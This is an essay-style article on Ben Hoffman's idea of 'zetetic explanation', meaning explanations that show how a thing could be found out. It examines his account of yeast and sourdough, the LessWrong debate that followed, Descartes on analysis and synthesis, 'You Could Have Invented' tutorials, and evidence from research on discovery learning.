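# Zetetic explanation: Ben Hoffman's case for explanations that show how a thing could be found out

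## The essay and its example of yeast

A zetetic explanation includes the inquiry by which people discovered, or could have discovered, the thing it explains. Ben Hoffman introduced the term in August 2018 in his essay "Zetetic explanation", published on his blog Compass Rose and on LessWrong, a forum about how to reason well. He thought such explanations should be central to good teaching, and he wrote one about yeast as an example.

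Hoffman once worked at GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do with the money they receive. His essay *drowning children are rare*, which mentions that he used to work there, disputes the low figures in circulation for the cost of saving a life. He writes on LessWrong as Benquo. His posts there between 2020 and 2025 cover Covid-19 mortality, vitamin D doses, debt and the autobiography of Malcolm X, and most link to his blog.

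### Definition

Hoffman describes a zetetic explanation as "an explanation that embeds in itself an inquiry into the thing". He first thought of calling it historical explanation, in the old sense of "history" as investigation, but that phrase already had another meaning, so he turned to the Greek word for seeking. Falbo, in *The Zetetic*, gives the Greek as *zētētikos*, roughly "proceeding by inquiry", and traces its philosophical use to the Pyrrhonian sceptics, who kept every question open. Falbo surveys "zetetic epistemology", the branch of academic philosophy that studies the norms of inquiry. Hoffman's use of the word is separate from that field's.

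Much of what people call explaining, Hoffman argues, leaves the inquiry out. In a nominal explanation, a teacher tells pupils what words to say about a thing. In a functional explanation, the teacher tells them how to interface with it now. In a formal explanation, they get its technical language with no connection to the ordinary means by which they find their way through life. Hoffman gives no specimens, so these sentences about yeast are illustrations and not his:

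- Nominal: "Yeast is a leavening agent."
- Functional: "Stir a packet of yeast into warm water, mix it with the flour, and leave the dough until it doubles in size."
- Formal: "*Saccharomyces cerevisiae* ferments glucose to ethanol and carbon dioxide: C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂."

All of these are correct. A pupil could use the nominal sentence to pass a vocabulary test, the functional one to bake a loaf, and the formal one to work out how much gas a gram of sugar yields. But a pupil who knew all of them still couldn't say where yeast comes from, or what to do if the shop had none.

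Hoffman's example of the failure is his high school chemistry course. It consisted largely of instructions to add one substance to another to get a third, along with formulas that he learned to manipulate. None of this resembled the skills of a castaway or time traveller in a story, who has to make things from what is lying around. He came away with the impression that chemicals were magical goods from a "Scientific-Industrial priesthood" whose temples were laboratories and factories. He didn't properly learn how a person might get copper or iron until the year before the essay, when he read Vaclav Smil's *Still the Iron Age* and David W. Anthony's *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language*. He names two further models, Richard Feynman's explanation of triboluminescence (the light some crystals give off when crushed) and, in mathematics, Paul Lockhart's *A Mathematician's Lament*. A LessWrong commenter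 described having the same trouble with statistical mechanics. Staring at the equations hadn't helped, and he planned to find out what problems the founders of thermodynamics had been trying to solve.

That plan makes zetetic explanation look like plain history, as another commenter said. The commenter added that the history is sometimes best left out, because a modern writer can find a cleaner series of questions than the one people really followed. Hoffman replied that a history is zetetic if it presents a path to discovery that makes the evidence clearer, but not if it merely lists the opinions people held, one after another, usually as a tale of progress. Similarly, a modernised treatment is zetetic if it leads the reader through well-chosen questions, but not if it just teaches current jargon. The path can therefore be one that nobody took, as long as a person could take it, as in the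 "You Could Have Invented" articles that a later commenter offered as good examples of zetetic explanation.

### From seeds to packaged yeast

The yeast account grew out of a conversation between Hoffman and his mother. She recalled that a science teacher's explanation of how people make bread had been a revelation to her. Hoffman pointed out that the lesson, though good, still presented bread as an industrial product that required specialised inputs such as yeast. His mother said she didn't really know what yeast was.

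Hoffman begins his explanation of yeast with seeds. Many plants store proteins and carbohydrates around their seeds, which help the seedlings grow once the seeds are in wet ground. Some animals look for the seeds with the most energy and drop a few of them elsewhere in their dung. Where this helps the plant spread, plant and animal may evolve together, and the seeds become richer in energy. Much of this can be observed directly, since birds eat grain and seedlings come up from droppings. The evolution is an inference, though Hoffman states it with little hedging.

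Hoffman turns next to grain. He asks readers to recall seeing wild grasses, which carry seed on stalks that look something like tiny heads of wheat. He concludes that wheat is a grass that evolved alongside humans until its seeds were plump and overnourished. The likeness is good evidence that wheat is a grass, but weaker evidence about what made its seeds plump. For that, the reader has to rely on the general story about seeds and the animals that eat them.

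One commenter thought Hoffman had told that general story badly by leaving out fruit. An animal destroys a seed by digesting it, but fruit gives the animal something soft and sugary to digest while the hard seed passes through. The commenter conceded that this hardly matters for wheat, since farmers keep some grain for sowing. Hoffman answered that a grain plant grows many similar seeds, any of which may become food or offspring. He guessed that before farming, some grasses did well near people because a few seeds got scattered or passed through undigested.

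Even a rich seed can be hard to digest. Humans lack the specialised guts that cattle and sheep use to break down plants, so they cook, soak, sprout or ferment grain. Hoffman appeals to experience, since many people who have eaten matzah or hardtack know that heat alone can leave bread hard to digest. The reader must take his word for the chemistry behind this, in which heating transforms the starch in the kernel, or look it up.

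The account moves beyond what a reader can see unaided when it reaches microbes. Hoffman writes that seeds sometimes split, exposing a little digestible carbohydrate on the surface, so microbes evolve to eat it. Some of them, especially fungi, produce substances that are toxic to people, while certain bacteria and yeasts turn hard-to-digest parts of wheat into something easier to digest. A reader can see a split kernel or mould, but has to take it on trust that several sorts of invisible organism live on grain and do different things to it, because Hoffman doesn't say how anyone discovered them.

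A reader who found the essay "largely lucid" got stuck here. They asked why microbes that come for the easy carbohydrate would break down the hard parts, and whether the water opens the kernel. Hoffman answered the first question with a selection effect. Most creatures that eat human food compete with humans for it, but people encourage the occasional one that turns non-food into food. This explains why people keep such microbes, but not how the microbes break down the hard parts. His answer about the water was more complete. He said that grinding opens the kernel and exposes far more energy than chance splits would, and that the microbes need water before they can make much use of that energy. The essay had left out both links, and this reader, who also wasn't sure what carbohydrates or fermentation were, couldn't supply them.

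Hoffman then offers a guess about prehistory. "Presumably", he writes, people noticed that flour left wet for a day or two before cooking made a tastier and more digestible porridge or cracker, and sauerkraut and other fermented foods may have had a similar origin. Anyone can repeat the experiment. According to Modernist Bread's *A Closer Look at the Science of Baker's Yeast*, a mixture of flour and water will more often than not start bubbling within a day or two, as wild yeasts and bacteria ferment it. This supports the claim that a cook could have made the discovery by accident. But Modernist Bread also notes that yeast is ubiquitous, so the bubbles don't show whether the microbes came from the grain, as Hoffman says, or from the air or the bowl.

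They also don't show what early bakers usually did. The commenter who had brought up fruit believed that the most common method historically was to put fruit in the porridge, because yeast is more plentiful on fruit than on seeds. Hoffman replied that this seemed likely given the model in his essay and, if true, was an important omission. Another commenter doubted it, arguing that yeast, unlike fruit, occurs wherever people live and that traditional sourdough contains only flour, water and salt. He added that the breads he knew of in Morocco and Iraq used no fruit, although fruit was easy to get around Baghdad. Hoffman's model makes the fruit method plausible but doesn't show how common it was, and neither commenter gave historical evidence.

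Hoffman then explains the starter. Wet flour holds a lot of energy but few useful microbes at first, so they take time to work through it, and they may not be the right ones. Eventually people realised that they could hold back some uncooked dough from a good batch and add it to the next. This gave the microbes a head start, which made the result quicker and more reliable. A home baker can test the speed by making one batch with old dough and one without. The head start is an inference, but a natural one once the reader accepts that microbes are at work.

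Hoffman also gives the essay's only procedure here, which is to mix flour, preferably wholemeal, with water, cover it, and add more of both each day until it bubbles. He says such a starter can "supposedly" stay active for generations. The recipe is sound. Neufeld (2020), in *Sourdough bread*, describes starting a culture in Ontario from cottage water and whole wheat flour. Neufeld also explains that lactic acid bacteria in the culture produce the acid that makes the bread sour. Hoffman mentions other microbes and says they improve the taste, but he doesn't explain why sourdough is sour.

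Hoffman briefly explains that people made bread because grain yields many calories per acre and keeps for a long time when dry, and because loaves travel better than porridge. He then turns to yeast, one of the microbes in the culture, whose two main by-products are alcohol and carbon dioxide. The gas puffs up dough and the alcohol affects the mind, so many food cultures came to pay special attention to leavened bread and beer. Readers can see dough rise and taste beer, but they must again take it on trust that one organism accounts for both.

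Hoffman says that in the 19th century people worked out how to isolate yeast from the rest of the culture. Bakers and brewers who knew exactly how much yeast they were adding could then use fixed rising times and temperatures and produce on a schedule. He presents this as fact, and a reader can look it up, but he names no one and describes no method. This brevity is odd in an account meant to show how people found yeast, because it explains how they got as far as a bubbling starter but not how they got from there to a single organism in a packet.

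Hoffman counts two losses from the change to standardised yeast. The bread lacks the digestive and taste benefits of the other microbes, and many people now know bread only as a recipe of shop-bought ingredients. The taste is easy to compare at home, but he offers no evidence for the digestive benefit beyond the general account of fermentation. His main complaint is the second loss, which is the same problem as in the chemistry course.

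### Benefits and difficulties

Hoffman had trouble saying what set his account apart, and called his remarks on it preliminary. He writes that such explanations tend to cross disciplines because a thing like yeast has both natural and social causes. But crossing disciplines isn't enough. A teacher could cover yeast as a literary motif, the chemistry of the yeast cell and the industrial use of yeast in bread without giving the class any real sense of how people found it.

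He calls zetetic explanations "empowering" in two senses. The first is that a reader can check them by looking up facts, by comparing the account with personal experience and a sense of what is plausible, and by asking whether the models behind it are coherent and simple. The stuck reader who asked about the hard parts of wheat was checking coherence, and found a real gap. These checks differ in strength, however. A kitchen experiment can show that a claim is wrong, but a false story about the past can be simple and plausible, as the exchange over fruit suggests.

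The other sense is that these explanations affirm that humans are basically competent to explore the world. Hoffman emphasises the process of discovery over the finished product, and hopes that readers will join in and perhaps surprise their teachers with something new. Not everyone in the thread agreed that the yeast account equips readers to do this, and one critic said that knowledge of this sort is entertainment that nobody can use.

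Hoffman admits that it is hard to know where to begin and where to stop, and says his own post could easily have been twice as long. His best suggestion is to watch the audience and keep returning to what both sides already understand, which is easier in conversation than on a blog. He also admits that both sides need patience, and that an explainer who covers botany, digestion and industrial history can't be expert in all of them and needs some courage, since mistakes are likely. Plain words may also fail to match the terms in the scientific literature. Hoffman thinks this last problem should be easy to solve, often by adding a single term. A reader who has met only "microbes" in the essay can find out much more after learning the name "lactic acid bacteria".

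Hoffman's account works back from a product to its origins, but he also allows for a teacher who begins with a puzzle and lets the class work forward, as Lockhart seems to favour in mathematics. He sees no reason not to do both, and suggests that the explanation can help the teacher decide which puzzles to set.

### Reception on LessWrong

Readers quickly connected the essay with *The Steampunk Aesthetic*, an earlier LessWrong post by someone who had helped pilot a tugboat south from Alaska and came away preferring machines with visible workings to the smooth, "magical" surfaces of Apple's devices. Hoffman said that his kind of explanation was the narrative complement to part of that post.

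A LessWrong moderator then promoted the essay to the site's curated posts, which the moderators recommend to all readers. The moderator called the question of what makes a good explanation one of the core questions of rationality, and predicted that most readers would become slightly better at explaining things. But the moderator also thought the concept was in a "relatively early poetry phase", and was hesitant to see people adopt it widely while it still rested on loose metaphors and individual examples. The moderator wanted it to aim for the rigour of "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", an essay by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, on a different side of the same subject. Hoffman agreed about the limits of the post, and wrote that he hoped it was "a beginning, not an end".

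## Following a procedure and being able to work one out

A commenter called Ikaxas defined zetetic explanation more sharply than Hoffman had. He was trying to interpret another commenter, Vaniver, who had written that some explanations are about "underlying generators" and others about "ritual behavior". Ikaxas began with procedural explanations, such as WikiHow instructions, which tell the listener what to do. A zetetic explanation may contain the same procedure, but it also includes the information the listener would have needed to discover it.

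His example was the recipe for a sourdough starter. He listed its generators, meaning the background knowledge from which a person could have thought of it, roughly as follows:

- Grain on its own is hard to digest.
- Microbes on the grain can make it easier to digest.
- A cook who creates an environment the microbes like can attract them and get them to work on the dough.
- They like environments with flour and water.

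A cook who knew these four things but had never heard of sourdough might well try leaving wet flour on the counter. The cook might not think of adding more flour every day, because the list doesn't include the fact that the microbes use up their food. The last item also comes close to restating the recipe. Ikaxas didn't claim that his list was fully correct, and he thought Hoffman's essay left out some of the generators too. But even an incomplete list is useful, because a reader can see which step doesn't follow.

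Vaniver's "ritual" means acting "by rite instead of by model", as when someone presses Ctrl-C to copy text. He meant no insult by the word. He connected it with Hoffman's functional explanation, which aims to produce the right behaviour whatever the learner thinks. Ikaxas wondered why he didn't just say "procedure". Said Achmiz, the essay's most persistent critic, objected more strongly. He argued that practical, specific knowledge lets people improvise and predict results, so it is wrong to call it ritual. This is a good reason to prefer "procedure", because a baker who knows why a dough has failed has practical knowledge but isn't merely following steps.

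Vaniver also described trying to switch keyboard layouts. He knew where every key was on the new layout, but his fingers kept going to the old places, and he gave up after a few weeks of typing seven words a minute. He told the story to show how habit differs from conscious knowledge. It also shows that a person can have a complete and correct model of a task and still do it badly.

Ikaxas then widened his definition. Feynman's account of triboluminescence, one of Hoffman's model explanations, doesn't teach a procedure, but it does mention sugar, which listeners already know. Ikaxas therefore suggested that the key feature of a zetetic explanation is that it connects abstract knowledge with concrete knowledge, and new knowledge with old, though he wasn't sure Hoffman meant this. The wider definition covers more of Hoffman's examples, but it leaves out inquiry, since a familiar comparison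 can make an idea easier to grasp without showing the listener how to find it out. The narrower definition is more useful for testing an explanation.

### Vaniver's five claims

Vaniver restated the essay's argument in terms of tools:

1. Using tools is different from inventing them.
2. Explanations reflect this difference, since one may do a lot for a person's use of tools and little for the ability to invent them, or the reverse.
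3. A style of explanation that focuses on whys and connections does more for invention.
4. People judge many explanations only by how well they improve tool use in a narrow way, perhaps because nothing else is easy to test, so those explanations are likely to be poor at improving invention.
5. It is desirable to be able to invent tools as well as use them.

Hoffman said that he basically agreed with this summary and that it deserved at least its own comment, and ideally its own post. It also made him see how much his essay had praised *episteme*, or theoretical knowledge, over *metis*, or practical know-how. Vaniver had expected him to find the summary slightly unsatisfying, because explanations aren't only about using things.

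Said replied that the first claim was trivially true as stated. He asked whether some explanations improve neither the use nor the invention of tools, and whether those that improve use also tend to improve invention. He found the third claim too vague to discuss and thought the fourth mixed several claims together. He found the fifth hard to take literally, because he couldn't imagine anyone preferring that people be unable to invent tools. If it meant that people currently have too little of this ability, then Vaniver needed to say how much they have and how much they ought to have.

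Vaniver answered that inventing is a special case of using, worth separating because it takes a different kind of mental work. He had only vague opinions about how explanations vary in practice. He also rejected the demand for measurements, comparing himself to someone who publishes advice on losing weight and trusts readers to know what they weigh and what they want to weigh.

The comparison is a reasonable defence of the fifth claim, but it doesn't help answer whether pupils who learn to use tools well also become better at inventing them. If they do, ordinary teaching may already achieve much of what Hoffman wants. Vaniver left that question open. He also conceded that there was "some real controversy" about the third claim, on which Hoffman's case depends. He wrote that a detailed botanical understanding of tubers seems unlikely to help anyone mash a potato, unless the habit of seeking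 connected knowledge leads people both to study botany and to improvise in the kitchen.

### The mashed potatoes

Vaniver had first defended the distinction with Hoffman's castaways and time travellers. He argued that characters in such stories who rely on rituals lose them, while those who rely on generators keep them. Said pointed out that this happens only because an author decides it will.

In one real case, some of Vaniver's housemates wanted to mash potatoes but had no masher, and they despaired of doing it with a fork. Vaniver told them to use a glass and demonstrated once. Nobody had taught him this. He had asked himself what in the kitchen would mash that many potatoes better than a fork. He thought his housemates were both impressed and a little embarrassed.

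Said asked what this had to do with the essay, since Vaniver hadn't needed the history of potato-mashing or the botany of tubers. Ikaxas replied that the history isn't necessarily the important part of a zetetic explanation. Vaniver needed only some idea of what makes a masher work. Ikaxas guessed that the idea was roughly that potatoes are pretty tough, so the tool must be hefty, and a glass is hefty enough.

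Said showed that a glass mashes potatoes better than a fork because of its shape, not its weight. Cooks boil potatoes before mashing them, and a boiled potato is so soft that it comes apart in the hand. A fork has little surface to press with, and that surface isn't at right angles to the handle, so it is awkward to bring down on potatoes in a pan. A glass has a broad, flat bottom, and because it is a cylinder, the cook can push it straight down. To separate weight from shape, Said imagined a fork with a solid lead core and a glass made of light plastic. If weight were what mattered, the fork would now be the better tool, and it plainly wouldn't be. He added that some real potato mashers are wooden cylinders with handles.

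Ikaxas's account had seemed plausible, and it gave the right answer, since a glass is heavier than many forks. People would discover the error only when they used the account to choose a different tool. A cook who believed it might reject a plastic beaker that would have worked, while one who knew that shape matters could try a jar or a mug. Said thought such a mistake did little harm in a kitchen, but that relying on this kind of knowledge in more serious matters would be "tremendously dangerous".

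A correct explanation of how a glass can mash potatoes may not describe how Vaniver thought of using one. Said suggested that Vaniver might have broken the act of mashing into its parts, or might have noticed that "for drinking out of" isn't a physical property of a glass. Both fit the story equally well. Vaniver pointed out that this kind of ability is hard to test, because nobody can ask him to mash potatoes three times and see whether he invents something each time. His success therefore shows that he could improvise, but not what knowledge he used or how he came to have it.

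Said's correction also supports explaining things this way. He could find the mistake only because Ikaxas had given reasons, which Said compared with what he knew about cooking. If Ikaxas had just said "use a glass", there would have been nothing to correct.

### Invented histories

Ikaxas's remark that the history isn't necessarily important fits Hoffman's view that the path of inquiry can be one that nobody took. Writers of "You Could Have Invented" articles take such paths deliberately. The LessWrong commenter who recommended the genre had found it through Gwern, in *You Could've Invented Transformers*, and dated it to at least 2012. But Chow had already used the title in 2006 for *You Could Have Invented Spectral Sequences*, which began as lecture notes in 1997.

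Spectral sequences are a tool for calculating homology groups, which mathematicians use to describe the holes in a shape. They have a reputation for being hard, and Chow blames teachers who don't show how anyone might have come up with the definition. He starts with a large calculation that divides into levels. If the levels didn't affect one another, a mathematician could work out each one separately and add up the results. Chow tries this, but it fails because the map used in the calculation can carry elements from one level to a lower one. He then finds that, with two levels, the result for each may be too large, and that a second calculation of the same kind, applied to the first results, corrects both. With more levels, the mathematician needs more rounds, and the series of improving approximations is the spectral sequence. Chow doesn't cover how people actually invented spectral sequences,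 but he refers readers to sources that do.

sigfpe (2006), in *You Could Have Invented Monads! (And Maybe You Already Have.)*, makes the reader do more of the work. Monads are a way of joining functions together in programming languages such as Haskell, where a function can affect the rest of the program only through the value it returns. Suppose a programmer has two functions, f and g, that each turn one number into another, and wants each to report that it has run. The new versions, f′ and g′, must return a pair, consisting of a number and a message. But f′ takes a single number, so the programmer can't feed it the pair that comes out of g′. The first exercise is to write a function, called bind, that solves the problem:

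bind f′ (y, s) = (z, s + t), where f′(y) = (z, t)

Here g′ returns the number y and the message s. Bind passes y to f′, which returns a new number z and a new message t, and then joins s and t.

The next problem looks quite different. Every non-zero complex number has two square roots and three cube roots. To find all six sixth roots of 64, a program must take the square roots, 8 and −8, find the three cube roots of each, and combine them in one list. This also needs a bind function, and so does a third problem, about random numbers. The reader gets nine exercises before sigfpe defines a monad as the structure that the three solutions share. He mentions that monads came from category theory, a branch of mathematics, but leaves the connection "for another day".

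One reader commented that he had been stuck on the seventh exercise for hours. He suspected a typo and proposed a different answer, then worked out that the published answer was right. He was right, though, that the text had mixed up two function names at one point. Hoffman hoped for this sort of checking, although the exercises probably contributed as much to it as the order of the explanation did.

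Some testimony also suggests that people can invent monads without being taught them. In a mailing-list exchange that Allbery (2010) took part in, the programmer Richard O'Keefe wrote that he had done so while building a set of parser combinators, small functions that a programmer joins together to read structured text. He didn't realise what he had invented until he read sigfpe's post. But he had already heard of parser combinators, so he had some prior knowledge to build on.

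Gwern proposes a tutorial on the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. Its inventors relied on a great deal of trial and error, so Gwern thinks retelling the real history would be "neither possible nor enlightening", and suggests an imaginary one instead. It would begin with a model that predicts the next word by counting short sequences of words. Such a model fails on rare combinations, so the next step is to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words. What the model learns from "the queen spoke" then helps it with "the king spoke". But the meaning of "bank" depends on the words around it, so the model needs to use a wider stretch of text. Repeatedly widening the window works poorly, because information from distant words gets lost. The history ends with the transformer's attention mechanism, which calculates how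 much weight each word should give to every other word.

Gwern admits that this last move is the hardest to motivate and may need a detour. He also leaves some parts of the design to experiment, such as the choice of normalisation (a way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a workable range). A neat chain of reasons for those parts would be misleading, since people kept what worked best in tests. Invented histories are prone to this fault because the writer already knows the answer and can choose only the problems that lead to it. When sigfpe writes that the reader would have been led "inexorably" to monads, he is leaving out the wrong turns. Chow says more modestly that readers could have invented spectral sequences "on a very good day".

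### Descartes and Yudkowsky

Descartes made a similar distinction in 1641. Critics of his *Meditations* had asked him to set out the argument like a work of geometry, starting with definitions and axioms, so that readers could take it in at a glance. In his Second Replies (published in modernised English by Early Modern Texts), he contrasts two methods of presentation. Analysis shows how the investigator arrived at a result. A reader who follows it attentively will understand the thing "as completely as if he had discovered it for himself". Synthesis deduces the result from definitions and axioms. In the translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Analysis*, he calls analysis the "best and truest method of instruction".

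Descartes made a similar complaint to Hoffman's, though Hoffman doesn't cite him. Descartes believed the ancient geometers knew about analysis and kept it to themselves "like a sacred mystery", much as Hoffman's chemistry course left him imagining a priesthood. Descartes also thought synthesis leaves many people believing they have learned more than they have.

He was clearer than Hoffman about the drawback. Analysis can't compel belief in a reader who is inattentive or wants to argue, because the conclusion depends on many small points, some of which the writer barely mentions. Synthesis can force even a stubborn reader to agree, since the writer can show that any step the reader denies was already contained in the earlier ones. The reader who got stuck on the microbes in Hoffman's essay had similar trouble, although he was attentive and the explanation really did leave out steps. A zetetic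 explanation may therefore be a good way to teach a willing reader but not to settle a dispute.

Cunning and Nolan (2016), in *Analysis versus Synthesis*, note that Descartes never formally defined the two methods. According to Timmermans, in *The Originality of Descartes's Conception of Analysis as Discovery*, the Scholastic tradition had held the reverse of his view, treating synthesis as the way to discover new things and analysis as the way to verify them. Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions and Descriptions of Analysis*, agreed with Descartes that analysis is the method of discovery, but they called synthesis the method of instruction. In their example, a researcher who wants to know whether a man descends from St Louis has to work back from son to father, but will usually explain the answer by starting with St Louis and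 working down. This is a serious objection to Hoffman, because the order in which a person finds something out may be slow and confusing for someone who just wants to know the answer. That order is most worth following if the learner will later have to trace a family tree of his own.

Hoffman links to *Truly Part of You* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that turns this into a test for the learner. Yudkowsky asks how he would regenerate a piece of knowledge if someone deleted it from his mind. One of his examples is a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice can copy this without understanding it, but he won't know what to do if he accidentally drops in an extra pebble. Someone who could have invented the system will know to take one out.

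The same test works on the yeast account. A reader who forgot the recipe but remembered that microbes live on grain, need water and multiply as they eat could probably work out how to make a starter, and might also think of saving some dough for next time. No reader could work out how to make packaged yeast from Hoffman's account, because he doesn't explain how anyone isolated it. Being able to regenerate a belief shows that it is connected to a person's other beliefs, but those may be wrong. For example, someone who believed that mashing requires a heavy tool could forget the idea of using a glass and reach it again by the same false reasoning.

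### Evidence from discovery learning

Hoffman's claim that zetetic explanation ought to be a cornerstone of good teaching is partly about what pupils learn. The nearest large body of evidence is on discovery learning, in which pupils have to find out some of the material for themselves. *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks, Aldrich and colleagues, 2011) reports two meta-analyses of a sample of 164 studies.

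The first analysis pooled 580 comparisons between unassisted discovery and explicit instruction, such as direct teaching or worked examples. Explicit instruction did better by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.44). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil who received explicit instruction did better than about 65% of those left to discover the material alone. The second analysis pooled 360 comparisons between discovery with help, such as feedback or prompts to explain one's reasoning, and other kinds of instruction. Assisted discovery did better by 0.30 standard deviations (0.23 to 0.36).

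The first result doesn't count heavily against Hoffman, because he doesn't want teachers to leave pupils to work things out alone. In his yeast account, the explainer does the finding out and the reader follows, which is closer to explicit instruction than to discovery. The second result doesn't show that he is right either, because the pupils in those studies did part of the work themselves, while someone who reads a zetetic explanation may do none. It supports sigfpe's exercises more than it supports Hoffman's essay.

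A later meta-analysis bears on his suggestion that teachers can combine puzzles with explanations. Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies between pupils who tried a problem before the teacher explained the concept and pupils who heard the explanation first. Pupils who tried the problem first did better by 0.36 standard deviations (0.20 to 0.51). But the results favoured explanation first for children in the second to fifth grades and for general skills that aren't tied to one subject. The last finding is awkward for Hoffman, who hopes to make people more confident explorers of the world in general, although it concerns the order of a lesson and not the content of the explanation.

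None of these comparisons isolates the distinctive part of a zetetic explanation, which is showing how a thing could be found out. To do that, a researcher would have to give two groups the same facts and procedure, but show only one group how these could be found out. The researcher would also have to test whether people could work out something new, such as how to make a starter when the usual flour isn't available. The difficulty Vaniver raises about testing invention is less serious here. Although nobody can invent the same solution three times, a researcher can give several hundred people a new problem once each and compare the groups.

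## Whether the reader can do anything new

Said Achmiz asked what he could do after reading the yeast account that he couldn't do before. He could already make sourdough, and he still couldn't make commercial yeast. This is the most serious challenge to Hoffman's claim that zetetic explanations are empowering. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some explanations fill in a unified picture of the world. Big History, which tells a single story from the origin of the universe to the present, is perhaps the purest example. Such pictures are valuable, but they take far more detail than Hoffman gives, it is hard to be sure that any part is correct, and they have practical uses only once they are very broad.
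2. Other explanations enable people to do particular things that they couldn't do before. These tend to be practical, specific and limited in scope.
3. The yeast account is too thin to provide the picture and too diffuse to serve as instructions.
4. An attempt to do both produces "insight porn", writing that gives a pleasant sense of understanding and nothing the reader can use.

He illustrated the last point with a video about how factories make jelly beans. A viewer may find it fascinating, but can't use what it teaches without a staffed factory, a global supply chain and machinery worth millions of dollars. Said described this knowledge as entertainment, and thought it did harm when viewers mistook it for a practical grasp of the world.

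Vaniver wondered whether the problem was only size, since a single brick is of little use even though walls are useful. Said replied that smallness was a lesser problem than mixing the two aims. He didn't believe that *The Adapted Mind*, an anthology of evolutionary psychology, and a dessert cookbook could both rank high on any one scale.

Said's own example of a good practical explanation was how to make vanilla extract. Most people don't realise that they can make it at home. Almost any flavour extract is a solution of flavour compounds in alcohol, which is an excellent solvent, so a cook can slice open some vanilla beans and leave them in vodka for several months. Said pointed out that this explanation was short and contained no history lessons.

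The recipe works, but the explanation is also close to what Hoffman wants. It includes the general fact that could have led a cook to the recipe, which is what Ikaxas meant by generators. A cook who understood it might also try lemon peel or mint. An explanation can therefore connect a recipe with a wider principle and still be useful, so the fourth premise is too strong. The example better supports the narrower complaint that Hoffman included a lot that nobody needs to make a starter, such as the stomachs of cattle and the calories in an acre of grain.

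### Bread without bought yeast

One reader asked why the quality of the yeast account mattered, since the essay was about a style of explanation. It mattered because the account was Hoffman's worked example, and because he said in the comments that he thought it met a standard of knowledge that his mother's school lesson had not. He described this as the standard assumed in stories about castaways, where a person can handle a thing and its precursors, or at least has an idea of how to learn to. Said answered that the explanation was "definitely, definitely not adequate", because Hoffman had never had to reinvent supermarket yeast. Hoffman replied that he had been explaining yeast's role in making bread, not in modern industrial breadmaking.

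Said didn't accept that only industry needs bought yeast. He asked for recipes without bought yeast for challah, brioche, pizza dough and a Russian black bread of wheat and rye, with results indistinguishable from the usual ones.

People leavened bread before they could buy yeast in packets. In *Yeast*, Stewart traces how leavened bread became the bread of Christian Europe. Pliny the Elder, in his *Natural History* of the first century AD, reports that bakers usually kept back some dough from the day before, much as Hoffman supposes. He also says that people in Gaul and Spain used the foam from beer, which made their bread lighter, and he describes leavens of millet or bran soaked in grape juice. The grape juice gives some support to the commenter who thought that early bakers used fruit.

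A skilled home baker can also raise all four of Said's breads this way. Bakers traditionally use sourdough for rye bread, because the acid restrains enzymes that would otherwise make the crumb gummy. Sourdough pizza is common. Panettone, an Italian bread rich in butter and eggs, traditionally rises on a sourdough culture, so the richness of brioche and challah doesn't rule out sourdough. But few of these breads would be indistinguishable from ones made with bought yeast, since the bacteria in the culture affect taste and texture. When Hoffman asked why he would care whether the results were indistinguishable, Said replied that this was just an unambiguous standard, and that a difference might not matter if the results were sufficiently better.

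A reader who had only Hoffman's essay couldn't bake any of the four. He gives instructions for making a starter but not a loaf, so the reader wouldn't know how much starter to add, how long to let the dough rise or how hot the oven should be. Vaniver took Hoffman's claim to be only about making the starter, and thought the essay was enough for that.

On this narrower reading, Hoffman is mostly right. A reader who didn't know how to make a sourdough starter could begin one from the essay alone. But his advice to feed it until it bubbles is slightly misleading, because the first bubbles often come from bacteria, and the yeast may need several more days before it can raise a loaf.

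Hoffman is also largely right about where the microbes come from. He told Said that the critical fact missing from textbook accounts is that yeast is "already on the flour". For *Influences of Ingredients and Bakers on the Bacteria and Fungi in Sourdough Starters and Bread* (2020), Reese, Madden, Joossens and colleagues had bakers from two continents make starters with the same recipe and ingredients. The microbes in the starters most resembled those in the flour, though the starters also shared some species with the bakers' hands.

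Said doubted that this fact was of any use. He pointed out that he could assume flour and water turn into a starter "by sheer magic" and the process would still work. That is true as long as nothing goes wrong. But if the mixture is still flat after several days in a cold kitchen, knowing that living things have to multiply in it gives a baker a reason to move it somewhere warmer, which assuming magic does not. A good recipe would mention the temperature anyway, so the explanation is most useful for problems the recipe's writer didn't foresee.

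He also asked why people leaven dough at all, what the two other common methods are, and whether and why they are unsuitable for bread. He thought a satisfying explanation has to answer "why X and not Y or Z?" as well as "why X?". Hoffman had said only that carbon dioxide makes dough "nicer to eat". The gas makes a loaf softer and easier to chew. Cooks can also raise a mixture with baking soda or powder, or by beating in air. Baking soda works well in soda bread, but it gives off its gas quickly, whereas yeast produces gas for hours while the dough becomes stretchy and gains flavour. Chemical leaveners also came into use only towards the end of the 18th century, so for most of history bakers didn't have that choice. Hoffman could have included all this without changing his method, and a path of inquiry is more informative when it covers the alternatives.

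### Cider from apples alone

When Said asked what the essay had enabled him to do, Hoffman suggested making hard cider from only fresh apples. Said searched the essay for "cider" and "apples" and found neither word. He could see how a reader might infer the method, since wild yeast is everywhere, eats sugar and produces alcohol. But he predicted that anyone who tried it by leaving apples out would produce something terrible and would be lucky to avoid food poisoning. He expected the reader to then look up proper instructions, which would call for special equipment and bought yeast, so the zetetic explanation would have added nothing.

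Said cited a cider-making website whose author insists on brewing yeast and wants nothing cruder. Another commenter found a more specific page on the same site. According to that page, most people at cider mills swear by wild yeast, because the yeast living there is well adapted to apples, but someone using wild yeast in a kitchen might get fantastic cider, horrible cider or vinegar. Said took this to support his view that a person needs detailed knowledge of a subject to accomplish anything in it.

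A third commenter looked at a question-and-answer page that Said had also linked. The page advised against wild yeast because few strains give good results, but it described the health risks as minimal once fermentation is complete and warned about black or blue mould. The commenter concluded that the problem was taste, not danger. Said replied that he had linked the page only to show that the result would be unsatisfactory. That left his remark about food poisoning with little support, although he is right to be wary of mould, since rotten apples can contain the toxin patulin.

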